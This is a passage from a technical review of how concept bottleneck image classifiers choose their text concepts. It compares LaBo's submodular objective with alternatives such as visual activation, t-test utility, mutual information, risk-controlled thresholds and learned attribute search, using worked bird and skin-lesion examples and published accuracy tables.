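where *m* is the mean of the concept's similarities over the classes and *s* is their standard deviation. For "long yellow bill" the approximation gives 0.0204, against an exact value of 0.0196. Discriminability in LaBo is thus roughly the squared relative spread of the class averages, which has several consequences for the lists it produces.

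Yang and colleagues introduce the score to find concepts that match many images of class *y* and few of other classes. But *D*(*c*) does not depend on *y*, so a peak on any class counts the same. Suppose GPT-3 had mistakenly written "bright red head" for the pelican, and the class averages were 0.18 for the pelican, 0.19 for the gull and 0.30 for the cardinal. The concept's shifted discriminability would be 0.028, higher than any candidate's in the table, so selecting by discriminability alone would put it first on the pelican's list. The main protection against this is the prompt, which asks for descriptions of the right bird. The concept would still be useful to the model, because the linear layer lets every class use every concept, but it would describe a pelican poorly.

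Yang and colleagues also expect a high *D*(*c*) to indicate that a concept belongs to only a few classes. This would be true if scores could fall to zero for the other classes, but CLIP's scores span a narrow range, so a concept that divides the classes into two large groups gets a higher *D*(*c*). For example, among 200 bird species, a concept that averages 0.30 on one species and 0.20 on the other 199 has a shifted discriminability of 0.0005. A concept that averages 0.30 on half the species and 0.20 on the rest has a value of 0.0201, nearly 40 times as much. Favoring broad distinctions may well be useful in a short list, but the paper describes a preference for concepts specific to a few classes.

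With the mean in the denominator, the formula can undesirably favour phrases that CLIP matches only weakly to any picture. A concept with class averages of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.27 has a shifted discriminability of 0.0013, while one with 0.20, 0.17 and 0.17 has 0.0030. The gap between the first class and the others is 0.03 in both cases, but the second concept scores more than twice as high because it matches images of every class less well.

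Coverage is also limited because it counts every candidate equally. If GPT-3 wrote forty variants of "lives near the coast", a concept that represents them gets credit for all forty, whether or not CLIP can detect it in a photograph. Coverage also treats similar wording as redundancy. "Red wings" and "yellow wings" have similar text embeddings, but the difference in color may be what separates two species.

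LaBo's objective penalises repetition only within a class, because neither the discriminability term nor the coverage term compares one class's list with another's. If "white feathers" ranks high for the pelican, the gull and the snowy egret, LaBo can select it three times, though the extra copies of its text embedding add no information. The finished bottleneck can therefore contain fewer than *N* × *k* different concepts.

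### The weights Yang and colleagues used

Yang and colleagues chose α and β by grid search on each dataset's development set, separately for each number of training images. The supplement to the published paper lists α = 10<sup>7</sup> for ten of the eleven datasets and 10<sup>8</sup> for ImageNet, with β ranging from 0 to 100. A large α makes sense because discriminability scores differ so little, but these values may be large enough for discriminability to overwhelm coverage. In a pool of 500 candidates, the coverage sum cannot exceed 500, because no cosine is larger than 1. With α = 10<sup>7</sup> and β = 1, replacing one concept with another whose *D*(*c*) is 0.0001 higher would add 1,000 to the discriminability term, twice the most that coverage could contribute. Taken at face value, many of these weights let coverage affect the selection only when discriminability scores are nearly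 equal.

In 11 of the 66 settings, including all six for ImageNet and three of the six for CUB, the selected β is 0, so coverage has no effect on the selection. The greedy algorithm then takes the *k* candidates with the highest *D*(*c*), which is the exact optimum, so the 63% guarantee isn't needed.

The code may not follow the printed formula exactly. Users must modify the source code of the apricot package before running the selection, according to the *LaBo* repository's instructions. If the code scales *D*(*c*) differently from the formula, a weight of 10<sup>7</sup> would have a different meaning.

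The supplement's list of weights also gives a bottleneck size of 2,000 concepts for CUB, or ten per species, instead of the 10,000 that the default would give. The 81.90% accuracy on CUB may therefore come from the smaller bottleneck.

### How much selection matters for accuracy

To test the objective, Yang and colleagues built bottlenecks with five selection methods and averaged their accuracy over the 11 datasets. "Similarity" takes the concepts with the highest sim(*y*, *c*) for their own class. | Training images per class | Random | Similarity | Coverage only | Discriminability only | Both |
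|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.24% | 54.59% | 59.73% | 60.99% | 63.03% |
| 2 | 64.71% | 61.42% | 65.93% | 66.49% | 67.79% |
| 4 | 70.42% | 67.17% | 70.82% | 70.93% | 71.88% |
| 8 | 74.07% | 72.66% | 74.71% | 74.81% | 76.08% |
| 16 | 78.29% | 77.32% | 78.90% | 77.90% | 79.10% |
| All | 85.06% | 84.88% | 85.60% | 85.31% | 85.71% |

The full objective has the highest average in every row. Its lead over random selection is 3.79 percentage points with one image per class and 0.65 points with all the data. Its lead over the better of its two parts falls from 2.04 points to 0.11, and a lead that small could easily be chance.

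Choosing by similarity is worse than choosing at random in every row. The concepts that best match a class probably include many general ones and many rewordings of the same feature, the two faults that Yang and colleagues tried to avoid. Coverage alone does better than random selection throughout, but with 16 images per class, discriminability alone scores 0.39 points below random, although Yang and colleagues write that either part of the objective alone does better.

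The comparison favours the full objective because only that method has a relative weight to tune, and the development sets used for tuning are much larger than the smallest training sets. On CUB, the development set has ten images per species, while the smallest training set has one. Some of the 3.79 points may therefore come from the extra labelled images used to choose α and β. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues report accuracy on the development set, so they tuned and evaluated on the same images.

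Selection also accounts for only part of LaBo's success with few images. With one image per class, the linear probe averages 51.69%, while a LaBo bottleneck with randomly selected concepts reaches 59.24%. This gain is about two thirds of full LaBo's advantage over the probe, and it must come from the rest of the method, including the GPT-3 descriptions and the initial weights.

All five methods keep 50 concepts per class. On nine of the 11 datasets, this gives more concepts than the CLIP embedding's 768 dimensions, and with that many, even random words can support an accurate classifier. This helps explain why the choice of concepts has little effect there once training data are plentiful. Yang and colleagues tested lists as short as one concept per class, but only with the full objective. The ablation therefore cannot show how much better the objective is than random selection at five concepts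 per class, where a good choice should matter more.

### What people thought of the selected concepts

Yang and colleagues also asked annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the concepts for factuality and groundability. Factuality is the share of a class's images that the annotators say the concept describes. To measure groundability, they took the ten images with the highest CLIP scores for the concept and calculated the share that the annotators agreed it described. For example, "red" would have low factuality as a concept for bananas. It would have low groundability for any class if CLIP ranked images of yellow fruit highest for "red".

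The study covered the five concepts with the largest weights for each of 20 random classes per dataset, in models trained on all the data. Three annotators saw each concept with ten images and two control images. For factuality, the controls came from other classes, and the researchers generally discarded the answers of annotators who selected one. In all, 477 people took part, and pairs of annotators agreed about 70% of the time. The table shows averages over the 11 datasets, with and without the selection objective:

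| Measure | LaBo's objective | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| Groundability | 14.1% | 22.5% |
| Not visual | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| Nonsensical | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| Unknown vocabulary | 10.2% | 10.5% |

The objective raises factuality by 1.2 points and lowers groundability by 8.4. It also slightly reduces the share of concepts in each of the three invalid categories. Yang and colleagues call the changes in factuality and groundability a trade-off. They think selecting for coverage and discriminability produces more varied and specific concepts, which are harder to match to images with CLIP, perhaps because it handles combinations of features poorly. They also note that the CIFAR images are so small that annotators had trouble judging them.

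The trade-off looks less even in the published supplement, where Yang and colleagues report separate results for the ten datasets other than ImageNet. The objective improved factuality on five datasets and reduced it on five, for an average gain of 0.4 points. It reduced groundability on all but HAM10000, including drops from 29.93% to 8.08% on UCF-101 and from 23.10% to 5.70% on CIFAR-10.

The main paper says that removing the objective lowered both measures on ImageNet. But if the published averages weight all 11 datasets equally, the averages and the ten known results imply that ImageNet groundability rose from about 35% to about 38%, so either the averages or the description of the ImageNet result must be slightly off.

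The formula for *D*(*c*) may also contribute to the drop in groundability. It favours phrases with low average similarity to the images and, among hundreds of candidates, phrases whose CLIP scores vary between classes for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Both kinds of phrase would help a classifier but look wrong to a person checking the highest-scoring images. The ratings cover only the full objective and random selection, not discriminability or coverage alone, so they cannot distinguish this explanation from the one Yang and colleagues give.

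The ratings also depend on the trained classifier, because it determines the five concepts that annotators see for each class. In the CIFAR-10 model, the second-strongest concept for "horse" is "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which evidently describes a truck. For "frog" it is "two short, sharp horns on its head". GPT-3 probably wrote both concepts for other classes, and the linear layer gave them large weights for "horse" and "frog".

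## Scoring concepts by visibility, usefulness and redundancy

LaBo's coverage term ignores the images, so it can reward concepts that describe nothing visible. This is especially likely with medical descriptions, because GPT-3 generates text about causes, risks and treatment as readily as about appearance.

### Visual activation

Sentences about treatment do end up as concepts in finished models. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained LaBo on skin lesion images from HAM10000 in *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification*. For one image of a basal cell carcinoma, which the model misclassified as a different disease, the concept that contributed most to the correct class was "early detection and treatment of skin lesions can help prevent skin cancer".

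Their remedy is the visual activation score, which is the standard deviation of a concept's scores over a set *X* of unlabelled images:

*V*(*c*) = stdev { *x* · *t<sub>c</sub>* : *x* ∈ *X* }

If four images score 0.22, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.30 on "waxy surface", *V* is 0.041, while scores of 0.24, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.25 on "considered to be low-risk" give a *V* of 0.005. Kim and colleagues add γ Σ *V*(*c*) to LaBo's objective, where γ is a third weight to tune. The greedy guarantee still holds because the new term, like discriminability, is a plain sum over the chosen concepts, and *V* is never negative.

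The variance of a concept's scores over all images is the variance between the class averages plus the average variance within the classes. LaBo's discriminability depends only on the class averages, which are unreliable when each class has one labelled image. *V* needs no labels and can draw on thousands of images. But because it also includes variation within classes, a phrase whose score changes with the lighting or the camera gets a high value even if it separates no diseases.

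The highest and lowest *V* values on HAM10000 look mostly sensible. The lowest went to phrases such as "at least one in their lifetime", and the highest to "dark brown or black mole with irregular borders". But the top five also included "nose, ears, lips, and hands", which are visible but rarely appear in a close-up of a lesion. A high *V* indicates that CLIP responds to a phrase, but not necessarily to what the phrase describes.

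Kim and colleagues computed *V* on three image sets: HAM10000 itself, ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

| Training images per class | LaBo | With *V* from HAM10000 | With *V* from ImageNet | With *V* from COCO | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5% | 53.2% | 48.5% | 47.7% | 44.4% |
| 2 | 44.9% | 45.4% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 44.5% | 47.4% | 50.3% | 48.5% | 44.9% |
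| 8 | 43.0% | 46.1% | 56.8% | 45.7% | 49.0% |
| 16 | 58.5% | 61.4% | 62.1% | 62.3% | 61.5% |
| All | 80.8% | 81.0% | 80.9% | 80.8% | 82.5% |

The score never lowers accuracy, but it makes almost no difference with all the training data. The gain of 16.7 percentage points with one image per class is less reliable than it looks. Accuracy with the HAM10000 score falls from 53.2% to 45.4% when the number of labelled images doubles, which suggests that accuracy depends heavily on which images are drawn, and Kim and colleagues don't report how much it varies over repeated runs. About two thirds of the images in HAM10000 show ordinary moles, so a classifier that always predicted "mole" would beat every result in the table except those in the last row.

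### Usefulness to one class

Another way to get visible concepts is to ask for them. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCBM*, prompted GPT-4 separately for the colour, shape, size and texture of each disease, and set the length of the phrases. They then selected concepts by their usefulness to one class, which they call utility. It is the statistic from Welch's *t*-test, a standard test of whether two groups have different means:

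*U*(*c*, *y*) = (μ<sub>*y*</sub> − μ<sub>other</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*y*</sub>² / *n<sub>y</sub>* + σ<sub>other</sub>² / *n*<sub>other</sub>)

Here μ, σ² and *n* are the mean score, the variance and the number of images, for class *y* and for all other classes together. Unlike LaBo's discriminability, *U* is high only if the concept scores higher on class *y* than on the other classes.

The pelican example from the previous section shows the effect. Suppose the class averages are the same as before, each of the three species has 30 images, and scores within each species have a standard deviation of 0.02.

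| Candidate for the white pelican | *U* | Rank by LaBo's *D*(*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| "long yellow bill" | 22.4 | 2 |
| "huge yellow beak" | 20.1 | 3 |
| "large white bird" | 7.2 | 6 |
| "white feathers" | 4.5 | 5 |
| "black wingtips" | 3.9 | 4 |
| "bright red head" | −7.7 | 1 |

The mistaken "bright red head" has the highest discriminability and the lowest utility, so this rule keeps it off the pelican's list.

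*U* rates each concept on its own, so the method needs a separate step to avoid repetition. It picks the candidate with the highest *U* and deletes every remaining candidate whose correlation with it exceeds 0.9 in absolute value. Then it picks the highest-scoring candidate left. If the bill and the beak correlate at 0.95, the second pick is "large white bird", whereas LaBo's full objective picked "black wingtips". If deletion would leave too few candidates to fill the list, the method raises the threshold by 0.1, and raising it from 0.9 to 1 removes the restriction.

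Chowdhury and colleagues justify this step by pointing to similar "concept response patterns", which suggests correlating the concepts' scores over images. However, their algorithm lists two text embeddings as the inputs to the correlation. Correlating text embeddings would treat concepts with similar wording as redundant, as LaBo's coverage term does.

AdaCBM also changes the classifier. A small trained network, the adapter, modifies each image embedding before the model compares it with the concepts, and a fixed mask lets each class use only its own concepts. Chowdhury and colleagues compared utility with submodular selection on HAM10000, both in LaBo's classifier and in their own:

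| Concepts per class | LaBo, submodular | LaBo, utility | AdaCBM, submodular | AdaCBM, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.0% | 73.8% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| 20 | 73.6% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| 50 | 74.7% | 76.8% | 82.1% | 81.9% |

With LaBo's classifier, selecting concepts by utility gives accuracy 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 points higher than submodular selection. With AdaCBM, submodular selection is ahead by 0.1 to 0.2 points, but the standard deviation of AdaCBM's accuracy over five runs is 0.3 to 0.9 points, so the two selection methods are effectively equal there. Even the text filters of Oikarinen and colleagues reached 81.8% with the adapter.

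This is probably because the adapter can move the image embeddings to suit whatever concepts it receives. It is trained only to produce correct diagnoses, so the score for "dome-shaped" can stop tracking domes. Training LaBo's classifier for longer also improved it more than utility selection did. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained LaBo for 10,000 epochs with submodular selection, it reached 75.6%, 77.7% and 80.3% at the three budgets, more than utility selection achieved with ordinary training.

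### Mutual information

Utility and correlation are two separate criteria, and a pairwise threshold can miss a concept that several others jointly make redundant. Mutual information handles both in one quantity. For the class *Y* and a set of concepts *C*, it is

*I*(*Y*; *C*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the class beforehand, measured as entropy, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the average uncertainty that remains once the concepts are known. A concept that repeats what the set already reveals leaves the second term unchanged and adds nothing.

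Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Concept Models*, used this to choose a few concepts for each image. On CUB, a trained network predicts 28 human-annotated attributes, such as wing colour, from the photograph, so their results do not involve CLIP scores. They trained one classifier on randomly masked attributes, with the mask as an additional input, so that it can predict the class from any subset. Since *H*(*Y*) is fixed, they look for the subset that minimises the entropy of the classifier's output. This is equivalent to maximising mutual information only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

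The two greedy searches tried were forward selection, which starts with no attributes and adds one at a time, and backward elimination, which starts with all 28 and removes one at a time.

| Attributes used | Backward elimination | Forward selection | Random | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4% | 16.1% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 46.4% | 26.9% | 18.9% |
| 6 | 75.5% | 62.6% | 55.5% | 42.7% |
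| 12 | 75.8% | 65.7% | 71.3% | 53.0% |
| All 28 | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% | – |

Six well-chosen attributes work as well as all 28, but the search can use all 28 predictions for an image to choose which six to keep. Backward elimination starts with the full model's answer and removes the attributes that least affect its confidence, so the six that remain may support an answer that depended on the removed attributes. Forward selection starts without that answer, and an attribute that makes the classifier confidently wrong also lowers the entropy, which probably explains why forward selection does worse than random choice at 12 attributes.

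The 63% guarantee for greedy selection doesn't hold here either, because mutual information is not submodular in general. Suppose a bird belongs to species A exactly when it has one of two markings but not both, and every combination is equally common. Neither marking alone gives any information about the species, but the two together determine it. The second marking therefore adds more information after the first has been selected than it would alone, which violates the diminishing returns that submodularity requires.

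The last column comes from 30 people recruited online, who each marked the relevant attributes for 30 bird photographs. Their choices were less useful to the classifier than random ones. The participants favoured general attributes such as shape and bill length, and seldom picked nape colour. Barker and colleagues point out that the participants were not bird experts and that the test measures usefulness to the model, not to a person identifying the bird. Still, a list that maximises information may consist of attributes its readers would not choose to look at.

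### Thresholds with a risk guarantee

The method in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* replaces a fixed number of concepts with limits on three losses. An object detector, Grounding-DINO, searches each training image for the concepts that GPT-3 wrote for its class and gives every match a confidence *t*. The method keeps the concepts with *t* ≥ 1 − λ, so a larger λ keeps more of them. The losses for the kept set are as follows:

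- Discriminability loss is 1 minus a ratio. The numerator is the total similarity between the image and the kept concepts, and the denominator is the total similarity between the image and all candidates of the other classes.
- Coverage loss is the average distance from each candidate of the class to the nearest kept concept, where distance is (1 − cosine)/2 between the texts.
- Diversity loss is 1 minus the sum of distances between all pairs of kept concepts, divided by the same sum for all candidates of the class.

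A researcher sets a limit α for each average loss. The method then takes *n* labelled images that it has set aside for calibration and finds the smallest λ for which

average loss on the *n* images ≤ α − (1 − α)/*n*.

It does this for each loss and uses the largest of the three λ values. The small correction allows for the chance that the calibration images were unusually easy. If the calibration images and a new image are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the expected loss on the new image is at most α. The theorem does not require the detector to be accurate.

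The guarantee limits only the average loss. A loss of 0.1 on 89% of images and 1 on the remaining 11% averages just under 0.2, so a limit of 0.2 allows complete failure on one image in nine, possibly all from the same few species. The guarantee also requires a λ that meets the limit. An image without any detections has a loss of 1 at every λ, so if such images are common enough, no λ is suitable. The method then sets λ to 1 and keeps everything, but the average loss may still exceed the limit. The loss calculation uses each image's true class, so the guarantee covers the concept labels used for training, not the predictions of the bottleneck trained on them.

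The detector's confidence determines the order in which concepts enter, and the losses determine how many are kept. None of the losses measures whether a concept is true of the image. The proof needs losses that never rise as the set grows, so they cannot penalise repetition. In the pelican example, "long yellow bill" alone has a coverage loss of 0.13, below the limit of 0.2 used in the experiments. The diversity limit, also 0.2, would require all five candidates, because removing even "huge yellow beak" raises the loss to 0.37. The final bottleneck contains every concept kept for at least one training image, so the method does not limit the total number of concepts in the model.

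The printed formula for discriminability also conflicts with the results. It defines similarity as 1 plus the cosine, which varies little between concepts. The ratio is therefore close to the number of kept concepts divided by the number of candidates for all other classes. On CIFAR-10, with equally long candidate lists, this ratio can hardly exceed one ninth, so the loss should be about 0.89 or more. The reported loss is 0.68, under a limit of 0.7, so the experiments probably used a different normalisation.

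On CUB, with a smaller CLIP encoder, the full method reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for the method of Srivastava and colleagues and 63.4% for LaBo. The full method also pastes image patches of rare concepts into other training images. This step raised its accuracy on the worst-classified species from 20.0% to 25.0%; the method of Srivastava and colleagues also scored 20.0%. The gain on that measure therefore comes from the extra training images, not the thresholds.

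### Random selection against the alternatives

In *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*, Liu, Zhang and Gu (2025) compared submodular with random selection at 5 to 20 concepts per class, fewer than in LaBo's ablation. They used all the training data and averaged accuracy over ten of LaBo's eleven datasets, leaving out ImageNet. Their model, HybridCBM, can also replace some of the text concepts with learned vectors, which are trained along with the classifier and translated into words afterwards.

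| Concepts per class | Submodular, text only | Random, text only | Gap | Gap with one fifth learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.21% | 80.95% | 2.26 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 84.27% | 82.88% | 1.39 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 84.75% | 83.65% | 1.10 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 84.93% | 83.85% | 1.08 | 0.00 |

The text-only columns compare selected and random concepts without the influence of learned vectors. Ten selected concepts per class give higher accuracy than twenty random ones, and by interpolation five selected concepts match about twelve random ones. Selection therefore makes the list considerably shorter to read, though the accuracy gap is only one to two points. The gap almost closes when learned vectors make up a fifth of the bottleneck, since they can supply what the text concepts lack.

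Selection also made the concepts somewhat more relevant. On CUB, GPT-3.5 labeled 38.3% of the submodular concepts as related to their class, against 30.9% of the random ones. When GPT-4o checked the model's top five concepts against photographs, the gap was smaller, with 48.5% for submodular selection and 47.3% for random.

In *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*, submodular selection has a larger average lead with fewer training images, but most of that lead comes from one dataset, HAM10000. Half of the concepts in these runs are learned vectors. With two images per class, submodular selection leads by an average of 2.83 points over eleven datasets, but by only 0.58 points without HAM10000, where it leads by 66.77% to 41.39%. With 16 images per class, leaving out HAM10000 shrinks the average lead from 0.95 to 0.14 points. Moles dominate HAM10000, so a change in how often the model answers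 "mole" could produce swings of this size. With all the training data, the eleven-dataset averages are 86.83% and 86.82%.

*Concept Flow Models* compares the widest range of scores. Its model sorts images down a tree of classes, and each of the four branching points has its own short concept list. The lasso method fits a logistic regression on all candidates, with a penalty that drives many weights to zero, and keeps the concepts with the largest total weights. The similarity method keeps the concepts that match the training images best on average. The orthogonality method uses a facility-location function, like LaBo's coverage term, to select texts that differ from one another. The candidates came from LaBo, and the paper's standard budgets are 60, 202 and 400 concepts for the whole model.

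| Selection | CIFAR-10 (60) | UCF-101 (202) | CUB (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 92.26% | 85.44% | 65.79% |
| Submodular | 87.18% | 83.29% | 59.71% |
| Orthogonality | 79.31% | 77.51% | 61.63% |
| Similarity | 83.79% | 80.85% | 52.08% |
| Random | 81.25% | 81.79% | 57.54% |

Lasso performs best on all three datasets, beating the runner-up by 2 to 5 points. It is the only method here that scores the candidates jointly by how well they predict the labels, so its lead may come as much from using labels as from the particular penalty. Submodular selection beats random selection by 1.5 to 5.9 points. Similarity and orthogonality each do worse than random on two of the three datasets. Orthogonality beats submodular selection on CUB, although the paper describes submodular selection as better than both.

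The tree makes these gaps larger than in an ordinary bottleneck. On CIFAR-10, each branching point has about 15 concepts, and a mistake near the top cannot be corrected lower down. With the same total budgets in a single layer, LaBo's submodular selection reached 90.93%, 84.62% and 65.13%, close to the tree's accuracy with lasso.

### When the choice of score matters

The choice of score matters when a model relies only on a short list of fixed text concepts. At five concepts per class, a good choice adds about two points on average, and more when the model divides its concepts among several small decisions. The benefit is probably larger when there are few labels, but the evidence for a large increase depends heavily on HAM10000. Random selection does about as well when the list is long and labels are plentiful, or when a trained part of the model, such as AdaCBM's adapter or HybridCBM's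 learned vectors, can compensate for a poor list. Random selection does better than a score that ignores redundancy, such as similarity on CUB.

"Random" in these comparisons means a random draw from descriptions that a language model wrote for the classes, so the candidates are already partly selected. Drawing phrases from a dictionary removes that advantage. In *Concept Flow Models*, dictionary phrases in a single layer with the budgets above reached 89.20% on CIFAR-10, 79.15% on UCF-101 and 52.23% on CUB. LaBo beats them by under two points on CIFAR-10's ten everyday classes and by about 13 points on CUB's 200 bird species, where a budget of two concepts per class leaves little room for phrases that don't help tell species apart.

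## Learning a short attribute list from labels

The scores in the previous section measure how useful each concept is. Yan and colleagues instead first train a classifier to find *K* directions in the embedding space that separate the classes, without using any concepts, and then look up the concepts closest to those directions. They call concepts "attributes" and their method "learning-to-search". It produces one list shared by all classes.

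### From free vectors to words

Training begins with *K* free vectors *e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e<sub>K</sub>*, each as long as a CLIP embedding. An image gets a score on each vector, as it would on a concept, and a linear layer turns the *K* scores into class probabilities. Let *p<sub>i</sub>*(*y<sub>i</sub>*) be the probability that the model gives to the true class *y<sub>i</sub>* of image *i*. Over a batch of *M* images, the classification loss is

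*L*<sub>ce</sub> = −(1/*M*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *p<sub>i</sub>*(*y<sub>i</sub>*).

Training changes the vectors and the linear layer together to lower this loss, while CLIP stays fixed.

This loss alone gives the vectors no reason to resemble text. When Semenov, Ivanov and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models*, drew a two-dimensional map of CLIP embeddings for CIFAR-10, the images formed one cluster and the texts another. A vector that separates images well may therefore be far from any phrase. To counter this, Yan and colleagues penalise each vector by its Mahalanobis distance from the candidates' text embeddings:

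*d<sub>j</sub>* = √( (*e<sub>j</sub>* − μ)<sup>T</sup> *Q*<sup>−1</sup> (*e<sub>j</sub>* − μ) )

Here μ is the mean of the text embeddings and *Q* is their covariance matrix, which records how far they spread in each direction. The distance counts a deviation as large if the texts themselves hardly vary that way. If they have a standard deviation of 0.2 along one axis and 0.05 along another, a step of 0.1 adds a distance of 0.5 on the first axis and 2 on the second. The full loss is

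*L* = *L*<sub>ce</sub> + λ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *d<sub>j</sub>*,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is lowest when every vector sits exactly at μ, where there may be no phrase at all, so it keeps the vectors in the general region of the texts without pulling them towards particular concepts.

After training, the method goes through the vectors in order and replaces each *e<sub>j</sub>* with the unused concept whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it. This step uses no images or labels. Finally, Yan and colleagues score all images on the *K* chosen concepts and train a new linear layer on those scores. This layer can start from the weights of the first linear layer, so it needs only light fine-tuning.

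### When the nearest concept is a poor substitute

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how the replacement can go wrong. A pelican photograph has embedding (0.6, 0.8) and a gull photograph (0.8, 0.6). The budget is one concept, since two independent concepts would already capture everything in two dimensions. Suppose training has produced the free vector (0, 1), on which the pelican scores 0.8 and the gull 0.6. The pool has three candidates:

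| Candidate | Embedding | Cosine with the free vector | Pelican's score | Gull's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "long yellow bill" | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.96 | 0.936 | 0.800 | 0.136 |
| "large white bird" | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.71 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0 |
| "pouch under the bill" | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.000 | −0.280 | 0.280 |

The search picks "long yellow bill", which keeps most of the gap between the two photographs' scores. If GPT-3 had not mentioned that concept, the search would pick "large white bird". Both photographs score the same on "large white bird", so retraining the linear layer could not separate them. "Pouch under the bill" would separate them better than the free vector does, but the search does not pick it because its cosine similarity to the free vector is lower. Cosine similarity weights all directions in the embedding space equally, whereas a classifier needs only the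 directions in which images of different classes differ.

A second weakness is that the classification loss does not determine the vectors. Suppose a class has weights *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> on the vectors *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>. Then

*a*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> = ½(*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>)(*e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>) + ½(*a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub>)(*e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub>),

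so a model with the vectors *e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub> and *e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub> can make exactly the same predictions. Their nearest concepts may be entirely different. The Mahalanobis penalty favours some of these equivalent solutions over others, but nothing favours the one with the best substitutes.

In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) saw this ambiguity in a similar model. They trained a two-layer linear classifier with eight vectors in the middle to tell real photographs from generated ones, and repeated the training five times. The classifier's overall direction barely changed between runs, with an average similarity of 0.96, but the individual vectors averaged only 0.29, even after the best possible matching. Two classes constrain the vectors much less than CUB's 200, so the instability on CUB is probably smaller, but Yan and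 colleagues don't report how much their lists change between runs.

### Comparison with other ways of choosing

Yan and colleagues compared their method with four that do not use labels. K-means groups the text embeddings into *K* clusters and takes the concept nearest each cluster's centre. SVD (singular value decomposition) finds the *K* main directions of the text embeddings and takes the concept most similar to each. The similarity method takes the concepts with the highest average score over all images, and uniform sampling draws concepts at random.

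| Method | CUB, 8 | CUB, 16 | CUB, 32 | CIFAR-100, 8 | CIFAR-100, 16 | CIFAR-100, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-search | 31.67% | 48.55% | 60.27% | 34.77% | 52.24% | 66.30% |
| Uniform sampling | 7.02% | 25.98% | 40.58% | 28.07% | 47.14% | 64.34% |
| K-means | 16.83% | 21.02% | 32.76% | 25.39% | 45.26% | 64.41% |
| Similarity | 4.73% | 9.72% | 18.00% | 26.75% | 45.61% | 62.79% |
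| SVD | 6.52% | 20.02% | 35.83% | 29.06% | 50.00% | 64.99% |

On CUB, 32 learned concepts beat a random draw by almost 20 percentage points. K-means, which spreads its choices across the pool, does worse than the random draw at 16 and 32 concepts, so choosing concepts for varied wording evidently doesn't help separate bird species.

On CIFAR-100 with 32 concepts, uniform sampling trails the method by only two points. The classes include beds, tigers and telephones, so almost any description of one class rules out most of the others. Two of the concepts the method chose are "Headboard and footboard" and "orange or yellow fur with black stripes". Bird species, by contrast, share a body plan, so a randomly drawn phrase about wings or legs may be equally true of most of them.

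None of the four baselines uses labels, so the table measures the value of labels together with the value of this particular search. A fairer rival would be another method that learns from labels, such as the lasso. LaBo comes closer, because its discriminability score uses class averages. Yan and colleagues gave it one or two concepts per class and put the same kind of linear layer on both lists:

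| Dataset | LaBo, one per class | Learning-to-search, same total | LaBo, two per class | Learning-to-search, same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 60.93% | 63.88% | 62.61% | 64.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.11% | 80.09% | 84.84% | 87.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.10% | 75.12% | 76.94% | 77.29% |
| Flower-102 | 80.98% | 87.26% | 86.76% | 89.02% |

With 200 concepts on CUB, learning-to-search outperforms LaBo by about three points. With only 32 concepts, it scores within a point of LaBo with 200, the fewest LaBo can use for CUB.

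The learned list also does better than CUB's human-written attributes. A classifier using CLIP scores for all 312 attributes reached 52.60% accuracy. With annotators' yes-or-no labels instead of CLIP scores, it reached 47.38%, slightly less than with 16 learned concepts.

### What the penalty contributes

Yan and colleagues also trained the vectors without a penalty and with a simpler one based on the average cosine distance to the candidates. The results on CUB were as follows:

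| Training loss | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | 64 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 31.67% | 48.55% | 55.88% | 60.73% |
| With cosine penalty | 28.96% | 47.35% | 58.27% | 63.25% |
| With Mahalanobis penalty | 30.76% | 47.87% | 60.27% | 64.25% |

The Mahalanobis penalty adds 4.4 points at 32 concepts and 3.5 at 64, but subtracts just under a point at 8. One possible reason is that the first few vectors capture broad differences that are easy to describe in English, such as red birds against brown ones. Later vectors would have to capture subtler differences and, without the penalty, would drift further from any text. The losses at 8 and 16 concepts are also small enough to be noise.

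The published CUB results for 8 and 16 concepts are the ones without a penalty. This is consistent with Yan and colleagues' grid search for λ, which included 0. If they chose λ by test accuracy, the reported accuracies are slightly too high.

### The 32 concepts for birds

The final list for CUB has 32 concepts, including clear visual descriptions such as "olive green back and wings" and "Broad white eyering". But six of the 32 mention a white throat, among them "distinctive white throat" and "distinctive white throat patch". The search can't pick the same concept twice, but it can pick rewordings, so two free vectors that point in similar directions can end up with nearly the same phrase.

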